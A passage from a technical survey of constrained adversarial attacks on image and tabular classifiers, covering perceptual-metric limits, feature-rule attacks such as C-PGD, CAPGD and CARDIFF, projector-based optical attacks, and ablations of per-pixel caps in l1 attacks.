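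Without projection, the low-frequency loss makes the perturbation too small to protect most images. Projection restores the protection but lowers PSNR by 4.5 dB (2.8 times the squared pixel error) and increases low-frequency distortion eightfold. Li and colleagues' claim that projection improves both protection and quality holds only in comparison with the second row.

The projection may not account for all of the recovery. The loss without projection, as printed, adds its three terms with equal weights and does not normalise their gradients, whereas the full method normalises them and introduces nine weights. When no gradients conflict, the published values give the attack gradient a total weight of 129, the SSIM gradient 26 and the low-frequency gradient 22. These weights strongly favour protection and might have restored it without projection. A run with the same weights and normalisation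 but no projection would separate the effect of the projection from that of the other changes.

The pairwise rule also doesn't remove every conflict, although Li and colleagues call the combined gradient conflict-free. Let three vectors point towards improvement in the attack, SSIM and low-frequency losses:

$$g=(1,0,0),\qquad h=(0,1,0),\qquad z=(-0.5,\,0,\,0.5).$$

Only $g$ and $z$ conflict. With the published weights, the update is $(118,\,26,\,20.5)$. Its inner product with $z$ is about −49, so the step increases the low-frequency distortion. The method projects $g$ against $z$ in one pair, but the pair of $g$ and $h$ adds the unprojected $g$ back with a much larger weight.

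### When the metric itself is fooled

All these methods rely on the visual metric being accurate. But faint perturbations can reverse a metric's ranking of which of two images is closer to a reference. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* tested this on 12,227 sets of images for which every human judge had chosen the same version as closer. Attacks using PGD, a single gradient-sign step or a change to one pixel each reversed some rankings, and slight warps designed to fool LPIPS also fooled other metrics.

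The perturbations in these tests increase an image's measured distance while barely changing how it looks. An LPIPS limit therefore excludes some invisible perturbations, so an evaluation under that limit may overestimate robustness. The opposite error, a small measured distance for a visible change, helps an attacker. The ranking tests did not search for such changes, but maximising the loss under an LPIPS limit favours them. The viewers' answers suggest that the Lagrangian attack found some.

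One remedy is to use a metric that is harder to exploit, such as E-LPIPS, which Kettunen and colleagues introduced in 2019. It averages LPIPS over many randomly transformed copies of the images. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* describes it as robust even to attacks that average their gradients over such transformations. Using E-LPIPS as a limit would multiply the computation in each step by the number of copies. A safeguard that needs less computation is to report a distance that the attack did not optimise, as Hua and colleagues did when they left PieAPP out of their comparison.

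### Adding a norm budget to a perceptual limit

An evaluator can also impose a norm budget alongside the perceptual limit, so that changes the metric fails to detect cannot become arbitrarily large. Enforcing the two limits one after the other is awkward because clipping pixels towards their original values never lengthens a perturbation under a p-norm but can increase its perceptual distance. For example, if a metric responds only to the sum of two pixel changes, the perturbation $(0.05,\,-0.05)$ has a distance of zero, but clipping it unevenly to $(0.03,\,-0.05)$ changes the sum to −0.02 and makes the distance positive. Clipping to the valid pixel range can also increase the perceptual distance, and the published pseudocode of both LPIPS attacks has no step that enforces this range. The attacker should check the LPIPS distance again after clipping.

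Recent attacks often control appearance through spatial frequency instead of a learned metric. *Season* (2026), an attack designed to transfer between models, separates the high-frequency part of the gradient and directs it at background textures. *DASH* (2026) learns how to weight several base attacks at successive stages. Neither approach by itself defines which perturbations are acceptable. *Frame the adversary* (2026) also criticises earlier frequency-based attacks for transforming the gradient without clearly describing the set onto which PGD projects. It proposes deriving the attack from an explicit constraint on the transformed perturbation.

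A constraint that limits each frequency separately can be much easier to handle than LPIPS. For two pixels, the low-frequency component is $(\delta_1+\delta_2)/\sqrt2$ and the high-frequency component is $(\delta_1-\delta_2)/\sqrt2$. If their limits are 0.01 and 0.04, the proposal $(0.05,\,0.01)$ exceeds the first limit because its components are 0.042 and 0.028. Clipping the low-frequency component to 0.01 and transforming back gives $(0.027,\,-0.013)$, which is the exact projection because the transform preserves distances. The feasible set remains convex after adding an $\ell_\infty$ budget and the pixel range, so Dykstra's method can find the nearest point that satisfies all three constraints.

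## Rules between features and limits of physical devices

Changing one value in a table row can make the row invalid, whereas a photograph remains valid after a small change to any pixel. For example, if a network traffic record lists the bytes sent, the bytes received and their total, changing only one of these values makes the record impossible. Physical devices also limit attacks, since a projector cannot emit every pattern that an attacker might compute.

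### A record whose parts must add up

A record might list 0.3 megabytes sent, 0.2 received and a total of 0.5. The rule is $x_1+x_2-x_3=0$, so its gradient is $h=(1,1,-1)$. No entry may change by more than 0.1 in one step. If the loss gradient is $(4,1,-1)$, removing its component along $h$ leaves $(2,-1,1)$.

| Step | New record | Sent + received | Total | Predicted gain in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
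| Ordinary PGD, sign of the gradient | (0.40, 0.30, 0.40) | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Projected gradient, rescaled | (0.40, 0.15, 0.55) | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Sign of the projected gradient | (0.40, 0.10, 0.60) | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

A projected step of any length keeps the sum exact, because the rule is linear. With several linear rules, projecting with the null-space matrix $P$ preserves all of them at once. A rule that a minimum may not exceed a maximum matters only when the two are equal. If the loss gradient for the minimum and maximum is then $(2,-1)$, the projection changes it to $(0.5,\,0.5)$, and both values rise by the same amount.

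Rounding can still break the rule afterwards. If the features are packet counts, a record of $(3.4,\,1.3,\,4.7)$ adds up, but it rounds to $(3,1,5)$, which does not. The attacker can instead round the two parts and recompute the total, which gives 4. According to Nishad and colleagues, ConAML, an earlier attack on industrial control systems, similarly splits the features into independent and dependent ones but can handle only linear rules.

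### How C-PGD turns rules into penalties

Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, wanted an attack that works for any data set once the user has listed its rules. Their constrained PGD, or C-PGD, maximises the classifier's loss minus a sum of penalties, one per rule. The penalties follow from how each rule is written:

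| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| $a\le b$ | $\max(0,\,a-b)$ |
| $a<b$ | $\max(0,\,a-b+\tau)$, with a tiny $\tau$ |
| $a=b$ | $\lvert a-b\rvert$ |
| $a$ must be a value from a list | distance to the nearest value in the list |
| both of two rules | sum of their penalties |
| at least one of two rules | smaller of their penalties |

More complicated rules are combinations of these. In a data set of web addresses, for example, an address that contains "http" must also contain a slash. If $a$ is the number of times "http" occurs and $b$ is the number of slashes, the rule is "$a\le0$ or $b>0$" and its penalty is $\min(\max(0,a),\,\max(0,\tau-b))$. For $a=2$ and $b=0$ the penalty is only $\tau$, and increasing $b$ by that tiny amount removes it, although a real address can only gain whole slashes.

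C-PGD gives every penalty a weight of one, so it has the same weakness as any method with fixed weights. The kink in $|a-b|$ also makes exact equalities especially hard to reach with fixed-size steps.

### What the repair operator does

C-PGD passes gradients only through the convex penalties and leaves the other rules to a repair function, which edits the record at each iteration. On loan data, one such rule links the monthly instalment $I$ to the loan amount $L$, the interest rate $R$ and the number of payments $T$:

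$$I=\frac{L\,R\,(1+R)^T}{(1+R)^T-1}.$$

A loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of 332.14. If the attacker lowers the loan to 9,500, a repair can set the instalment directly to 315.54, whereas a penalty would only move it toward that value.

Repair does not use the loss, so it can undo the attack. In the traffic example, raising both parts by 0.1 and recomputing the total gives $(0.4,\,0.3,\,0.7)$. This step has a predicted gain in loss of 0.3, but it would lower the loss by 0.7 if the gradient entry for the total were −6 instead of −1. Projection avoids this because it accounts for the total before the step.

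Repair can also push a record out of its size budget. The repair above moved the total by 0.2, and clipping that change to 0.1 would break the sum again. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, linear rules avoid this conflict because shrinking the whole perturbation towards a valid original preserves them. Shrinking can break other rules, such as one requiring the third entry to be the ratio of the first two. The records $(1,\,2,\,0.5)$ and $(3,\,4,\,0.75)$ satisfy that rule, but their midpoint $(2,\,3,\,0.625)$ does not, because two thirds is about 0.667. C-PGD's published formula repairs the record before returning it to the budget, so a repaired rule may fail again.

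### Why plain PGD produced no valid records

Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues tested the attacks on two neural networks, one for loan decisions and one that detects botnet traffic. The loan data, LCLD, has 10 rules between features, and the traffic data, CTU-13, has 360. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the final record fooled the model, obeyed every rule and stayed within an $\ell_2$ budget. The figures are percentages of the attacked records.

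| Data | Attack | Valid and within budget | Model fooled, ignoring rules | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | PGD | 0.00 | 22.20 | 0.00 |
| LCLD | PGD, then a solver | 2.43 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LCLD | C-PGD | 61.68 | 22.03 | 9.85 |
| LCLD | MoEvA2 | 100.00 | 99.90 | 97.48 |
| CTU-13 | PGD | 0.00 | 100.00 | 0.00 |
| CTU-13 | PGD, then a solver | 100.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CTU-13 | C-PGD | 0.00 | 17.57 | 0.00 |
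| CTU-13 | MoEvA2 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |

Plain PGD changes each feature without regard to the others, so a record that must satisfy an exact formula will almost never do so afterwards. Repairing the finished record with a solver also failed, because the solver either found no valid record near PGD's result within the budget or found one that the model classified correctly.

On CTU-13, C-PGD fooled the model far less often than PGD and still produced no valid record. Simonetto and colleagues attribute this to the 360 penalty terms, whose gradients point in many directions and sometimes oppose one another. Raising the number of iterations from 1,000 to 2,000 made no difference. MoEvA2, the evolutionary search, succeeded on every record, so valid adversarial examples existed and C-PGD failed to find them. MoEvA2 starts from copies of the original record, which already obeys all the rules.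 It still needed many generations, with a success rate of 12.92% after 100 and 99.48% after 500.

A defender can exploit this weakness by adding new rules. Simonetto and colleagues added binary features that equal 1 when exactly one of two existing features is at or above its average, and required the attacker to keep each new feature consistent with its pair. This definition has no useful gradient. On LCLD, C-PGD's success rate fell from 9.85% to zero and MoEvA2's from 97.48% to 80.43%, although the attacker knew the added rules.

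### CAPGD and the contribution of each component

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, suspected that C-PGD failed because of its fixed step schedule, its inability to react to stalled progress, the lack of a validity check between iterations and its single starting point. Their successor, CAPGD, makes these changes:

- **Step size:** it starts at twice the budget. At set checkpoints, the attack halves it if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the penalised loss, or if the best value has not improved since the last checkpoint and the step size did not change there.
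- **Momentum:** each update also includes part of the previous one.
- **Repair:** after every iteration, any feature defined by a formula is set to the value that the formula gives.
- **Starting points:** the attack runs once from the original record and once from a random point within the budget.

The tests of CAPGD used an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, five kinds of neural network and four data sets: LCLD, CTU-13, URL (phishing addresses) and WiDS (survival in intensive care). For the TabTransformer model on URL, robust accuracy was 91.9% under C-PGD and 10.9% under CAPGD. On CTU-13, neither attack affected any of the five models.

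The comparison probably understates how well C-PGD can perform, because it ran for 10 iterations instead of the 1,000 used in 2021. Its steps start at a tenth of the budget and shrink tenfold at intervals that depend on the length of the run. With 10 iterations, the printed schedule shrinks them after every step. If each gradient is scaled to length one, the whole run can cover only about a ninth of the budget.

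The ablation compares CAPGD with versions that each lack one component. The table shows robust accuracy (%) for some of the models, and a higher figure than CAPGD's means the missing component mattered.

| Data, model | Full CAPGD | No repair | No start from the original | No random start | No adaptive step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL, TabTransformer | 10.9 | 10.9 | 11.8 | 12.6 | 34.6 |
| URL, TabNet | 19.3 | 19.2 | 27.6 | 29.7 | 34.4 |
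| LCLD, VIME | 2.6 | 17.9 | 7.1 | 7.3 | 3.6 |
| LCLD, TabNet | 6.3 | 30.4 | 33.1 | 10.8 | 7.3 |
| WiDS, TabNet | 10.2 | 10.1 | 20.7 | 17.5 | 42.3 |

The adaptive step matters most on URL and WiDS, while repair makes a difference only on LCLD, probably because LCLD contains exact formulas, such as the one for the instalment, whereas the example rules for URL are inequalities and if-then conditions. Simonetto and colleagues conclude that all the components contribute, but the ablation has no version without momentum, and every version failed completely on CTU-13.

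CAPGD can return an invalid record. Its repair step enforces only the rules that define a feature by a formula, and it runs after the projection onto the budget, so it may move the record outside the budget. The attack returns the record with the highest penalised loss, which may be invalid even if an earlier record was valid. In the evaluation, a separate check tests every rule, the predicted label and the size of the change, and an invalid record counts as correctly classified.

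Their combined attack, CAA, runs CAPGD first and then runs MoEvA2 on the records where CAPGD failed. On CTU-13, CAA reduced TabNet's accuracy from 96.1% to zero, so CAPGD's failure there again did not mean the model was robust. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) still uses CAPGD and CAA as its constrained attacks.

### One perturbation for many records

C-PGD and CAPGD compute a new perturbation for each record. CAPX, the universal version of the attack by Nishad and colleagues, searches for a single perturbation that works on many records, including records outside the training set. Like the single-record version, it alternates between updating the perturbation and updating the multipliers, but it uses up to 400 training records and keeps a separate multiplier and penalty weight for each record-rule pair.

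The baselines are ConAML and UAP, an older universal attack that ignores rules between features. The table shows success rates (%) on 3,000 unseen records with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.4.

| Data | CAPX | ConAML | UAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD, loans | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| IDS, network traffic | 58.3 | 10.3 | 4.4 |
| IoMT, traffic from medical devices | 75.4 | 35.1 | 0.0 |
| SWaT, water treatment | 49.6 | 10.7 | 0.0 |
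| WADI, water distribution | 12.2 | 1.1 | 0.0 |

CAPX took between 3 and 19 seconds to compute each perturbation, compared with at least 280 seconds for the baselines. The tests used normal records that the model had classified correctly, so a successful attack on the traffic and water data causes a false alarm rather than hiding an intrusion.

The form of the rules plausibly explains the low rate on LCLD. A shared perturbation can preserve a sum in every record. For example, adding $(0.1,\,-0.05,\,0.05)$ keeps the sum correct in any traffic record where it was already correct. But no fixed change to the loan and the instalment can satisfy the instalment formula for every borrower, because the right change depends on the interest rate and the term. With a separate perturbation for each record, the same method succeeded on 45.2% of loan records.

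The two water systems came with no rules, so Nishad and colleagues learned one from the data. They looked for a vector $c$ whose inner product with every normal training record is about zero. For records that obey the sum rule, $(1,1,-1)$ is such a vector. On SWaT, the average inner product was about 0.01 for normal test records and 0.17 for anomalous ones. A perturbed record counts as valid if its inner product with $c$ is at most the average for normal records plus one standard deviation.

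This is a weak test of validity because a single vector, such as the sum of all the suitable ones, lets violations of different relations cancel out, and because the limit applies on one side only. Plain PGD, run separately on each record, passed the test and fooled the model on 32.8% of SWaT records, but on none of the loan records, where the known formulas applied. Since CAPX provides no guarantees for individual records, its success rates depend on this check and are only as reliable as the rules in use.

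### A diffusion model as a learned projection

When no formula gives the nearest valid record, an attacker can train a model to move records towards valid ones. *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (Dogoulis, Bernier and colleagues, 2025) does this with a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from data in many small steps. Its attack, CARDIFF, alternates several PGD steps with several denoising steps.

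Let $\Phi(x)$ be the sum of the squared rule violations. After each denoising step has produced a record $x'$, the method adds $\gamma d$, where $d=-\nabla\Phi/\|\nabla\Phi\|_2$ is the direction that reduces the violation fastest. The step length is

$$\gamma=\frac{\langle \hat x_0-x',\,d\rangle+\lambda\,\Phi\,\|\nabla\Phi\|_2}{1+\lambda\,\|\nabla\Phi\|_2^2},$$

where $\hat x_0$ is the diffusion model's current estimate of the clean record and $\lambda$ sets the importance of the rules. For a very large $\lambda$, the length becomes $\Phi/\|\nabla\Phi\|_2$, which is the Newton correction described earlier. Dogoulis and colleagues report good results with $\lambda$ near zero. The length then depends only on how far the estimate lies in the direction $d$. If it lies the opposite way, $\gamma$ is negative and the step increases the violation, so this setting relies heavily on what the diffusion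 model has learned about valid records.

They tested the attack on a version of the loan data with six rules:

| Attack | Robust accuracy (%) | Constraint violation $\Phi$ |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.6 | 29.9 |
| C-PGD | 51.4 | 14.3 |
| CAPGD | 30.8 | 157.8 |
| CARDIFF | 39.8 | 1.8 |

CARDIFF reduced the average violation to 1.8, about an eighth of C-PGD's, and fooled the model more often than PGD did. Some records still broke the rules, but the average does not show how many. It can be high because of one badly broken record among many valid ones, or low even when every record breaks a rule slightly. The robust accuracy also seems to count invalid records as successful attacks, since plain PGD had produced no valid records on the earlier version of these data. CARDIFF's figure is therefore not comparable with the stricter results for CAPGD above.

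The method does not guarantee valid records. It needs differentiable rules and a starting record close to realistic data. Each cycle also ends with denoising, which may push the record outside its perturbation budget. Repairing the final records and checking them against every rule would show how many of the near-valid ones an attacker could use.

### Clipping in a projector's coordinates

Some limits are simple in one set of coordinates and complicated in another. In *Optical Adversarial Attack*, Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan (2021) fool a classifier by projecting a pattern of light onto an object, which a camera then photographs. The classifier's gradient applies to the photograph, but the attacker controls only the projector, whose input $f$ must lie between 0 and 1 for each pixel and colour. The photograph is

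$$g=\mathcal T(f)=V\,\mathcal M(f)+b .$$

Here $\mathcal M$ is the projector's brightness response, $V$ describes how the surface mixes and reflects the three colours at each pixel, and $b$ is the background light. To project a proposed photograph onto the achievable ones, the attack computes the input that would produce it, clips that input to the valid range and applies $\mathcal T$ to the result.

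Suppose there is one colour, with $\mathcal M(f)=f^2$, $V=0.5$ and $b=0.2$. If the attack proposes a brightness of 0.75, the projector would need an input of about 1.05. Clipping that input to 1 and mapping back gives 0.70. The projector also cannot produce a brightness of 0.10, because the background light alone gives 0.20. An ordinary clip to the pixel range would accept both values.

Clipping gives the nearest achievable brightness when there is one colour, but it may not when colours mix. Suppose two colours have the mixing matrix with rows $(0.5,\,0.25)$ and $(0.25,\,0.5)$, and there is no background light. The proposal $(0.825,\,0.6)$ then requires brightness signals of $(1.4,\,0.5)$. Clipping these to $(1,\,0.5)$ gives the photograph $(0.625,\,0.5)$, which is 0.22 from the proposal, while the achievable photograph $(0.705,\,0.66)$ is only 0.13 away. Clipping can also increase the measured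 change, as it can with an LPIPS limit, so the attacker should check the size limit on the photograph again after clipping.

If the projector model is accurate, the projector can always emit the final pattern. To calibrate the model, Gnanasambandam and colleagues take six photographs of each scene. They also recommend a narrower input range than 0 to 1, because the estimated mapping becomes unstable at high intensities and its inverse becomes unstable in the dark. When they left out the device constraint, the attack required colours that the projector could not produce on the object.

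The attacks were tested by photographing the lit objects and classifying the photographs. Of 64 targeted attacks on four objects, 31 worked, including all 16 on a cardigan but only three on a teddy bear. In a separate test on a book, the method succeeded for 10 of 15 target classes, while an earlier method that applied one colour correction to the whole scene succeeded for three.

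## Which constraints cost the attacker most

When an attack fails under several constraints, the failure doesn't show which constraint stopped it. Evaluators usually find out with an ablation. They run the attack with every constraint, then tighten or drop one, run it again and compare the success rates. The model, images, loss, number of iterations and other constraints must stay the same, because a change in any of them could also explain the difference.

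Dropping a constraint also means that perturbations that violate it count as successes. The CAPGD ablation described earlier removed parts of the attack but kept every constraint, so it measured the quality of the search, not how much a constraint hinders the attacker.

### What a cap costs on a linear loss

Suppose the loss is linear in four pixel values, with the gradient $(5,4,1,1)$. The $\ell_1$ budget is 1, no value may change by more than a cap $c$, and the pixel range is wide enough not to matter. Croce and Hein's rule for the steepest step then gives the best perturbation. It moves the most sensitive pixel to its limit, then the next most sensitive, until the budget runs out.

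| Cap $c$ | Best perturbation | Gain in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 5 |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | 4.5 |
| 0.25 | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 2.75 |

Halving the cap once reduces the attacker's gain by only 0.5, because the second pixel is almost as useful as the first. Halving it again reduces the gain by another 1.75, because half of the budget now goes to pixels with a gradient of 1. The effect of a cap therefore depends on how quickly the gradient entries fall off after the largest ones.

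Lagrange multipliers express the same thing as prices. For a budget $B$ near 1, the gain has a simple formula in each range of the cap, and its slopes are the two multipliers:

| Cap | Gain in loss | Price of the budget | Price of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | $4B+c$ | 4 | 1 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | $B+7c$ | 1 | 7 |
| below 0.25 | $11c$ | 0 | 11 |

With a cap of 0.4, raising the budget by 0.01 would add 0.01 to the loss, while raising the cap by 0.01 would add 0.07. With a cap below 0.25, extra budget adds nothing, since every pixel reaches its cap before the budget runs out. Gains per unit can't be ranked directly when the constraints have different units, such as LPIPS and $\ell_1$ norm. One way to compare them is to loosen each limit by the same percentage. At a cap of 0.4, 10% more budget adds 0.1 to the loss and 10% more cap adds 0.28.

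A constraint's Lagrange multiplier is also accurate only for small changes. At a cap of 0.4 the gain is 3.8, and a multiplier of 7 predicts that raising the cap to 1 would add 4.2, but it adds only 1.2. With a linear loss, any error in predicting the gain from raising a cap is an overestimate, because the attacker takes the best opportunities first. This isn't guaranteed for a neural network's loss, so the effect of dropping a constraint altogether has to be measured with an ablation.

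Success rates also depend on a threshold, the rise in loss at which the model errs. If that rise is 4.2, the attack works with caps of 1 and 0.5 but not with 0.25, so the first halving seems to have no effect. If a rise of 2.5 is enough, neither halving seems to have any effect. A constraint can therefore seem not to weaken the attack just because the attack raised the loss more than it needed to, which is most likely when nearly every attack succeeds anyway.

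### Constraints that overlap

Dropping constraints one at a time can be misleading when two of them limit the same thing. In the linear example with a cap of 0.25, suppose that a detector also rejects any image in which some value has changed by more than 0.25. Dropping only the cap or only the detector leaves the gain at 2.75, because the other still imposes the same limit. Dropping both raises the gain to 5.

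The opposite error can also occur. Let the gradient be $(5,5,1,1)$ with no cap, and let one constraint forbid changes to the first pixel and another forbid changes to the second. The best gain under both constraints is 1. Dropping either one restores the full gain of 5, so each appears to reduce the gain by 4. These reductions add up to 8, but the two constraints together reduce the gain by only 4.

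Four runs cover every combination of two constraints: with both, with each alone and with neither. Ten constraints would need 1,024 runs. An evaluator with many constraints can at least test the attack with both constraints removed from each pair that seems likely to overlap, such as a norm budget and a perceptual limit.

### A cap on single values in $\ell_1$ attacks

An $\ell_1$ budget limits the total change but lets the attacker concentrate it on a few values. Shirian and colleagues tested how much the success of $\ell_1$ attacks depends on this concentration. They kept the budget fixed and limited the change to any single value, starting with no cap, then setting it to 64/255 and halving it until it reached 2/255.

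The experiments used three attacks, $\ell_1$-APGD, SLIDE and FMN. FMN searches for the smallest successful perturbation and adjusts its norm budget as it goes. Each attack ran for 100 steps against six ordinary classifiers, for 18 settings in total. The budget was 4 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 20 on ImageNet, and the joint projection described earlier enforced all the limits at every step. An attack succeeded if it changed the label of a correctly classified image and stayed within every limit.

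The cap for each setting is the tightest one at which the attack kept at least 95% of its uncapped success rate. Each cell below gives that cap in units of 1/255, then the success rate (%) without and with it.

| Data set, model | $\ell_1$-APGD | SLIDE | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 16: 96.0 → 92.7 | 32: 90.8 → 88.6 | 16: 96.0 → 92.3 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 8: 96.9 → 93.0 | 32: 89.3 → 88.1 | 16: 96.4 → 95.0 |
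| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 8: 97.5 → 93.9 | 32: 93.3 → 91.8 | 8: 96.2 → 92.4 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 2: 97.4 → 98.3 | 8: 91.4 → 87.3 | 2: 92.2 → 89.9 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 4: 89.0 → 85.0 | 8: 86.3 → 83.4 | 8: 89.7 → 88.8 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 (a transformer) | 4: 63.5 → 67.3 | 8: 71.1 → 68.3 | 16: 76.0 → 74.0 |

The median cap was 8/255, and no setting needed a cap looser than 32/255, about an eighth of the pixel range. The median share of success kept was 97%, but the selection rule already guarantees at least 95%, so the caps are the more informative result. The caps depend somewhat on this threshold. Requiring 99% raises the median cap to 32/255 and the loosest to 64/255, while requiring 90% leaves the median at 8/255.

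The perturbations changed much more than the success rates. In the median setting, the largest change to any value fell by 80% and the effective support nearly tripled. Effective support is $\|\delta\|_1^2/\|\delta\|_2^2$, which equals $k$ when the perturbation is spread evenly over $k$ values. In the linear example, it rises from 1 to 2 to 4 as the cap tightens.

A cap of 4/255 leaves the attacker plenty of room on a large image. To use up a budget of 20 at that cap, the attacker must change at least 1,275 values, and an ImageNet input of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. The cap weakens the attack only a little, which suggests that many pixels are nearly as useful to the attacker as the best ones, like the first two in the linear example.

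To check whether the capped attacks had simply used less of the budget, Shirian and colleagues reran the uncapped attack on each image where the capped attack had succeeded, using the capped perturbation's total as the budget. With $\ell_1$-APGD on the ImageNet ResNet-50, the median largest change was 0.457 without the cap and 0.016 with it. The uncapped attack still succeeded on 97% of these images, so both kinds of perturbation work but differ in how they spread the change. On the same model, a cap of 4/255 also reduced the median LPIPS distance from 0.0155 to 0.0049, though no human viewers judged the images.

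How much the cap hinders the attacker also depends on the $\ell_1$ budget. When Shirian and colleagues halved that budget, the selected cap became looser in ten settings and stayed the same in eight. They suggest that a larger budget gives the attack more room to redistribute the change, though they did not test this. For a single image and an ideal attacker, at least, a larger budget can never raise the smallest cap that still allows success. A ranking of constraints at one budget may therefore not hold at another.

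### The cap on adversarially trained models

Shirian and colleagues repeated the test with two of the attacks on four models trained to resist adversarial examples. The table gives the tightest cap that kept 95% of the uncapped success, again in units of 1/255.

| Data set and training | $\ell_1$-APGD | SLIDE |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_1$ | 32 | 64 |
| CIFAR-10, three norms | 64 | 64 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | none | 64 |
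| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ | none | 4 |

"None" means that even with a cap of 64/255, the attack lost more than 5% of its successes. The median over these eight settings is 64/255, eight times the median for ordinary models. One plausible reason is that a model trained on $\ell_\infty$ perturbations already withstands small changes to every value, so large changes to a few values work better.

These caps are based on few successful attacks. Against the first two models, the attacks succeeded on only 8% to 13% of the images. The apparent exception, 4/255 in the last row, comes from a weak attack. SLIDE fooled that model on just 6.0% of the images (44 of 731), compared with 20.8% for $\ell_1$-APGD. SLIDE kept the little success it had under the cap, but this is hardly any evidence of how much the cap would lower a strong attack's success rate.

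### Clipping a finished perturbation

How an evaluator enforces the cap can matter far more than the cap itself. In the linear example, an attack without a cap returns $(1,0,0,0)$. Clipping that result to a cap of 0.5 leaves $(0.5,0,0,0)$, which gains 2.5. An attack that applies the cap from the start puts the other half of its budget on the second pixel and gains 4.5.

Shirian and colleagues compared the two procedures on 4,750 CIFAR-10 images using a ResNet-18, with a cap of 16/255 and a budget of 4. The figures are success rates in percent.

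| Attack | No cap | Cap at every step | Clipped at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$-APGD | 95.6 | 92.2 | 46.7 |
| FMN | 96.0 | 91.9 | 3.8 |

Enforcing the cap inside the attack loop was 45 points better than post-hoc clipping for $\ell_1$-APGD and 88 points better for FMN. An evaluator who used only post-hoc clipping would have estimated that the cap made the attacks lose 49 and 92 points, but they lose only about 3 and 4 points when they can adapt to it.

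Clipping weakens FMN more, probably because FMN searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. It therefore stops close to the decision boundary, where removing almost any part of the perturbation returns the image to its correct label. $\ell_1$-APGD keeps raising the loss until its iterations run out, so some of its perturbations go far enough past the boundary to remain adversarial after clipping.

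### Higher success under a tighter cap

A cap only shrinks the feasible set, so it cannot help an ideal attacker. Yet on the ImageNet transformer, the success rate of $\ell_1$-APGD rose from 63.5% without a cap to 78.75% with a cap of 32/255, a gain of 122 images out of 800. The uncapped attack had missed adversarial examples in its feasible set, so the difference between the two rates reflects both that failure and how much the cap restricts the attacker.

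In the uncapped results, SLIDE reached 71.1% and FMN 76.0% on the same model, so $\ell_1$-APGD missed some adversarial examples.

How much the cap appears to reduce the attack's success depends on the baseline. With a cap of 4/255, $\ell_1$-APGD succeeded on 67.25% of the images, which is 106% of its uncapped rate but only 85% of the best rate it reached under any cap. If the 95% requirement were measured against that best rate, 4/255 would fail it, and the selected cap for this setting would have to be looser.

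It is not clear why a cap would help the search. It may keep the attack from using up its budget early on a few pixels whose gradients shrink or reverse after large changes. Small changes to many pixels stay closer to the region where the gradient is accurate.

The capped runs also used the new joint projection, while each uncapped attack used its original implementation. SLIDE's original implementation projects onto the ball and then onto the box, so part of the effectiveness SLIDE seems to retain under a cap may come from a better projection.

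An evaluator can correct some of these errors without rerunning the attack. A perturbation that succeeds under a tight cap also satisfies every looser cap, so it should count as a success under those too. With this rule, the uncapped success rate of $\ell_1$-APGD on the transformer is at least 78.75%, and the measured success rate can no longer rise as the cap tightens.

### More restarts and more steps

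If a weak search causes the anomaly, a longer search should reduce it. Shirian and colleagues ran three such comparisons. The arrows point from the normal attack's success rate (%) to the stronger attack's.

| Model | Stronger attack | Cap | Without cap | With cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | $\ell_1$-APGD, 5 restarts instead of 1 | 16/255 | 95.6 → 98.1 | 91.8 → 93.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | FMN, 500 steps instead of 100 | 16/255 | 96.0 → 96.4 | 91.9 → 92.9 |
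| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | $\ell_1$-APGD, best of 5 runs instead of 1 | 64/255 | 88.7 → 92.4 | 92.7 → 94.4 |

On CIFAR-10, extra effort helped about equally with and without the cap, and the stronger attacks succeeded about 96% as often under the cap as without it. The estimate for that model therefore seems sound.

The ImageNet comparison used 700 images on which the capped attack had done better by 4 points. Five runs cut this lead to 2 points, as one would expect if the uncapped search had been too short, but did not remove it. After five runs, the attack succeeded on 18 images only with the cap and on 4 only without it, an imbalance unlikely to arise by chance ($p\approx0.004$). FMN with 500 steps showed a larger gap on the same images, succeeding on 95.0% with the cap and 90.3% without it.

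The comparison kept only the run with the highest cross-entropy out of five, so it may have missed cases where a different run fooled the model. More importantly, it used the ResNet-50, where the anomaly was small. Nobody reran the transformer with more restarts, so it is unknown how much of its 15-point rise would disappear.

Shirian and colleagues also ran the $\ell_1$ version of AutoAttack, without a cap, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. It succeeded on 98.5% of them, compared with 96.2% for $\ell_1$-APGD and 95.7% for FMN. Even on this easy model, the single attacks used as baselines had success rates 2 to 3 percentage points lower than AutoAttack's.

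### A similar cap with a much larger budget

*Don't Waste the Noise* (Shirian and Vadaei, 2026) studies attacks on defended models under a similar cap. Its budget allows an average change of 4/255 per value, or about 48 in total on a CIFAR-10 image instead of 4. The cap varies randomly from pixel to pixel around 12/255, so an attack has to change about a third of all values to use the whole budget.

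Their attack adds a term to the loss that steers the budget towards sensitive pixels:

$$\frac{\lambda}{Db}\sum_i (M_i-1)\,|\delta_i| .$$

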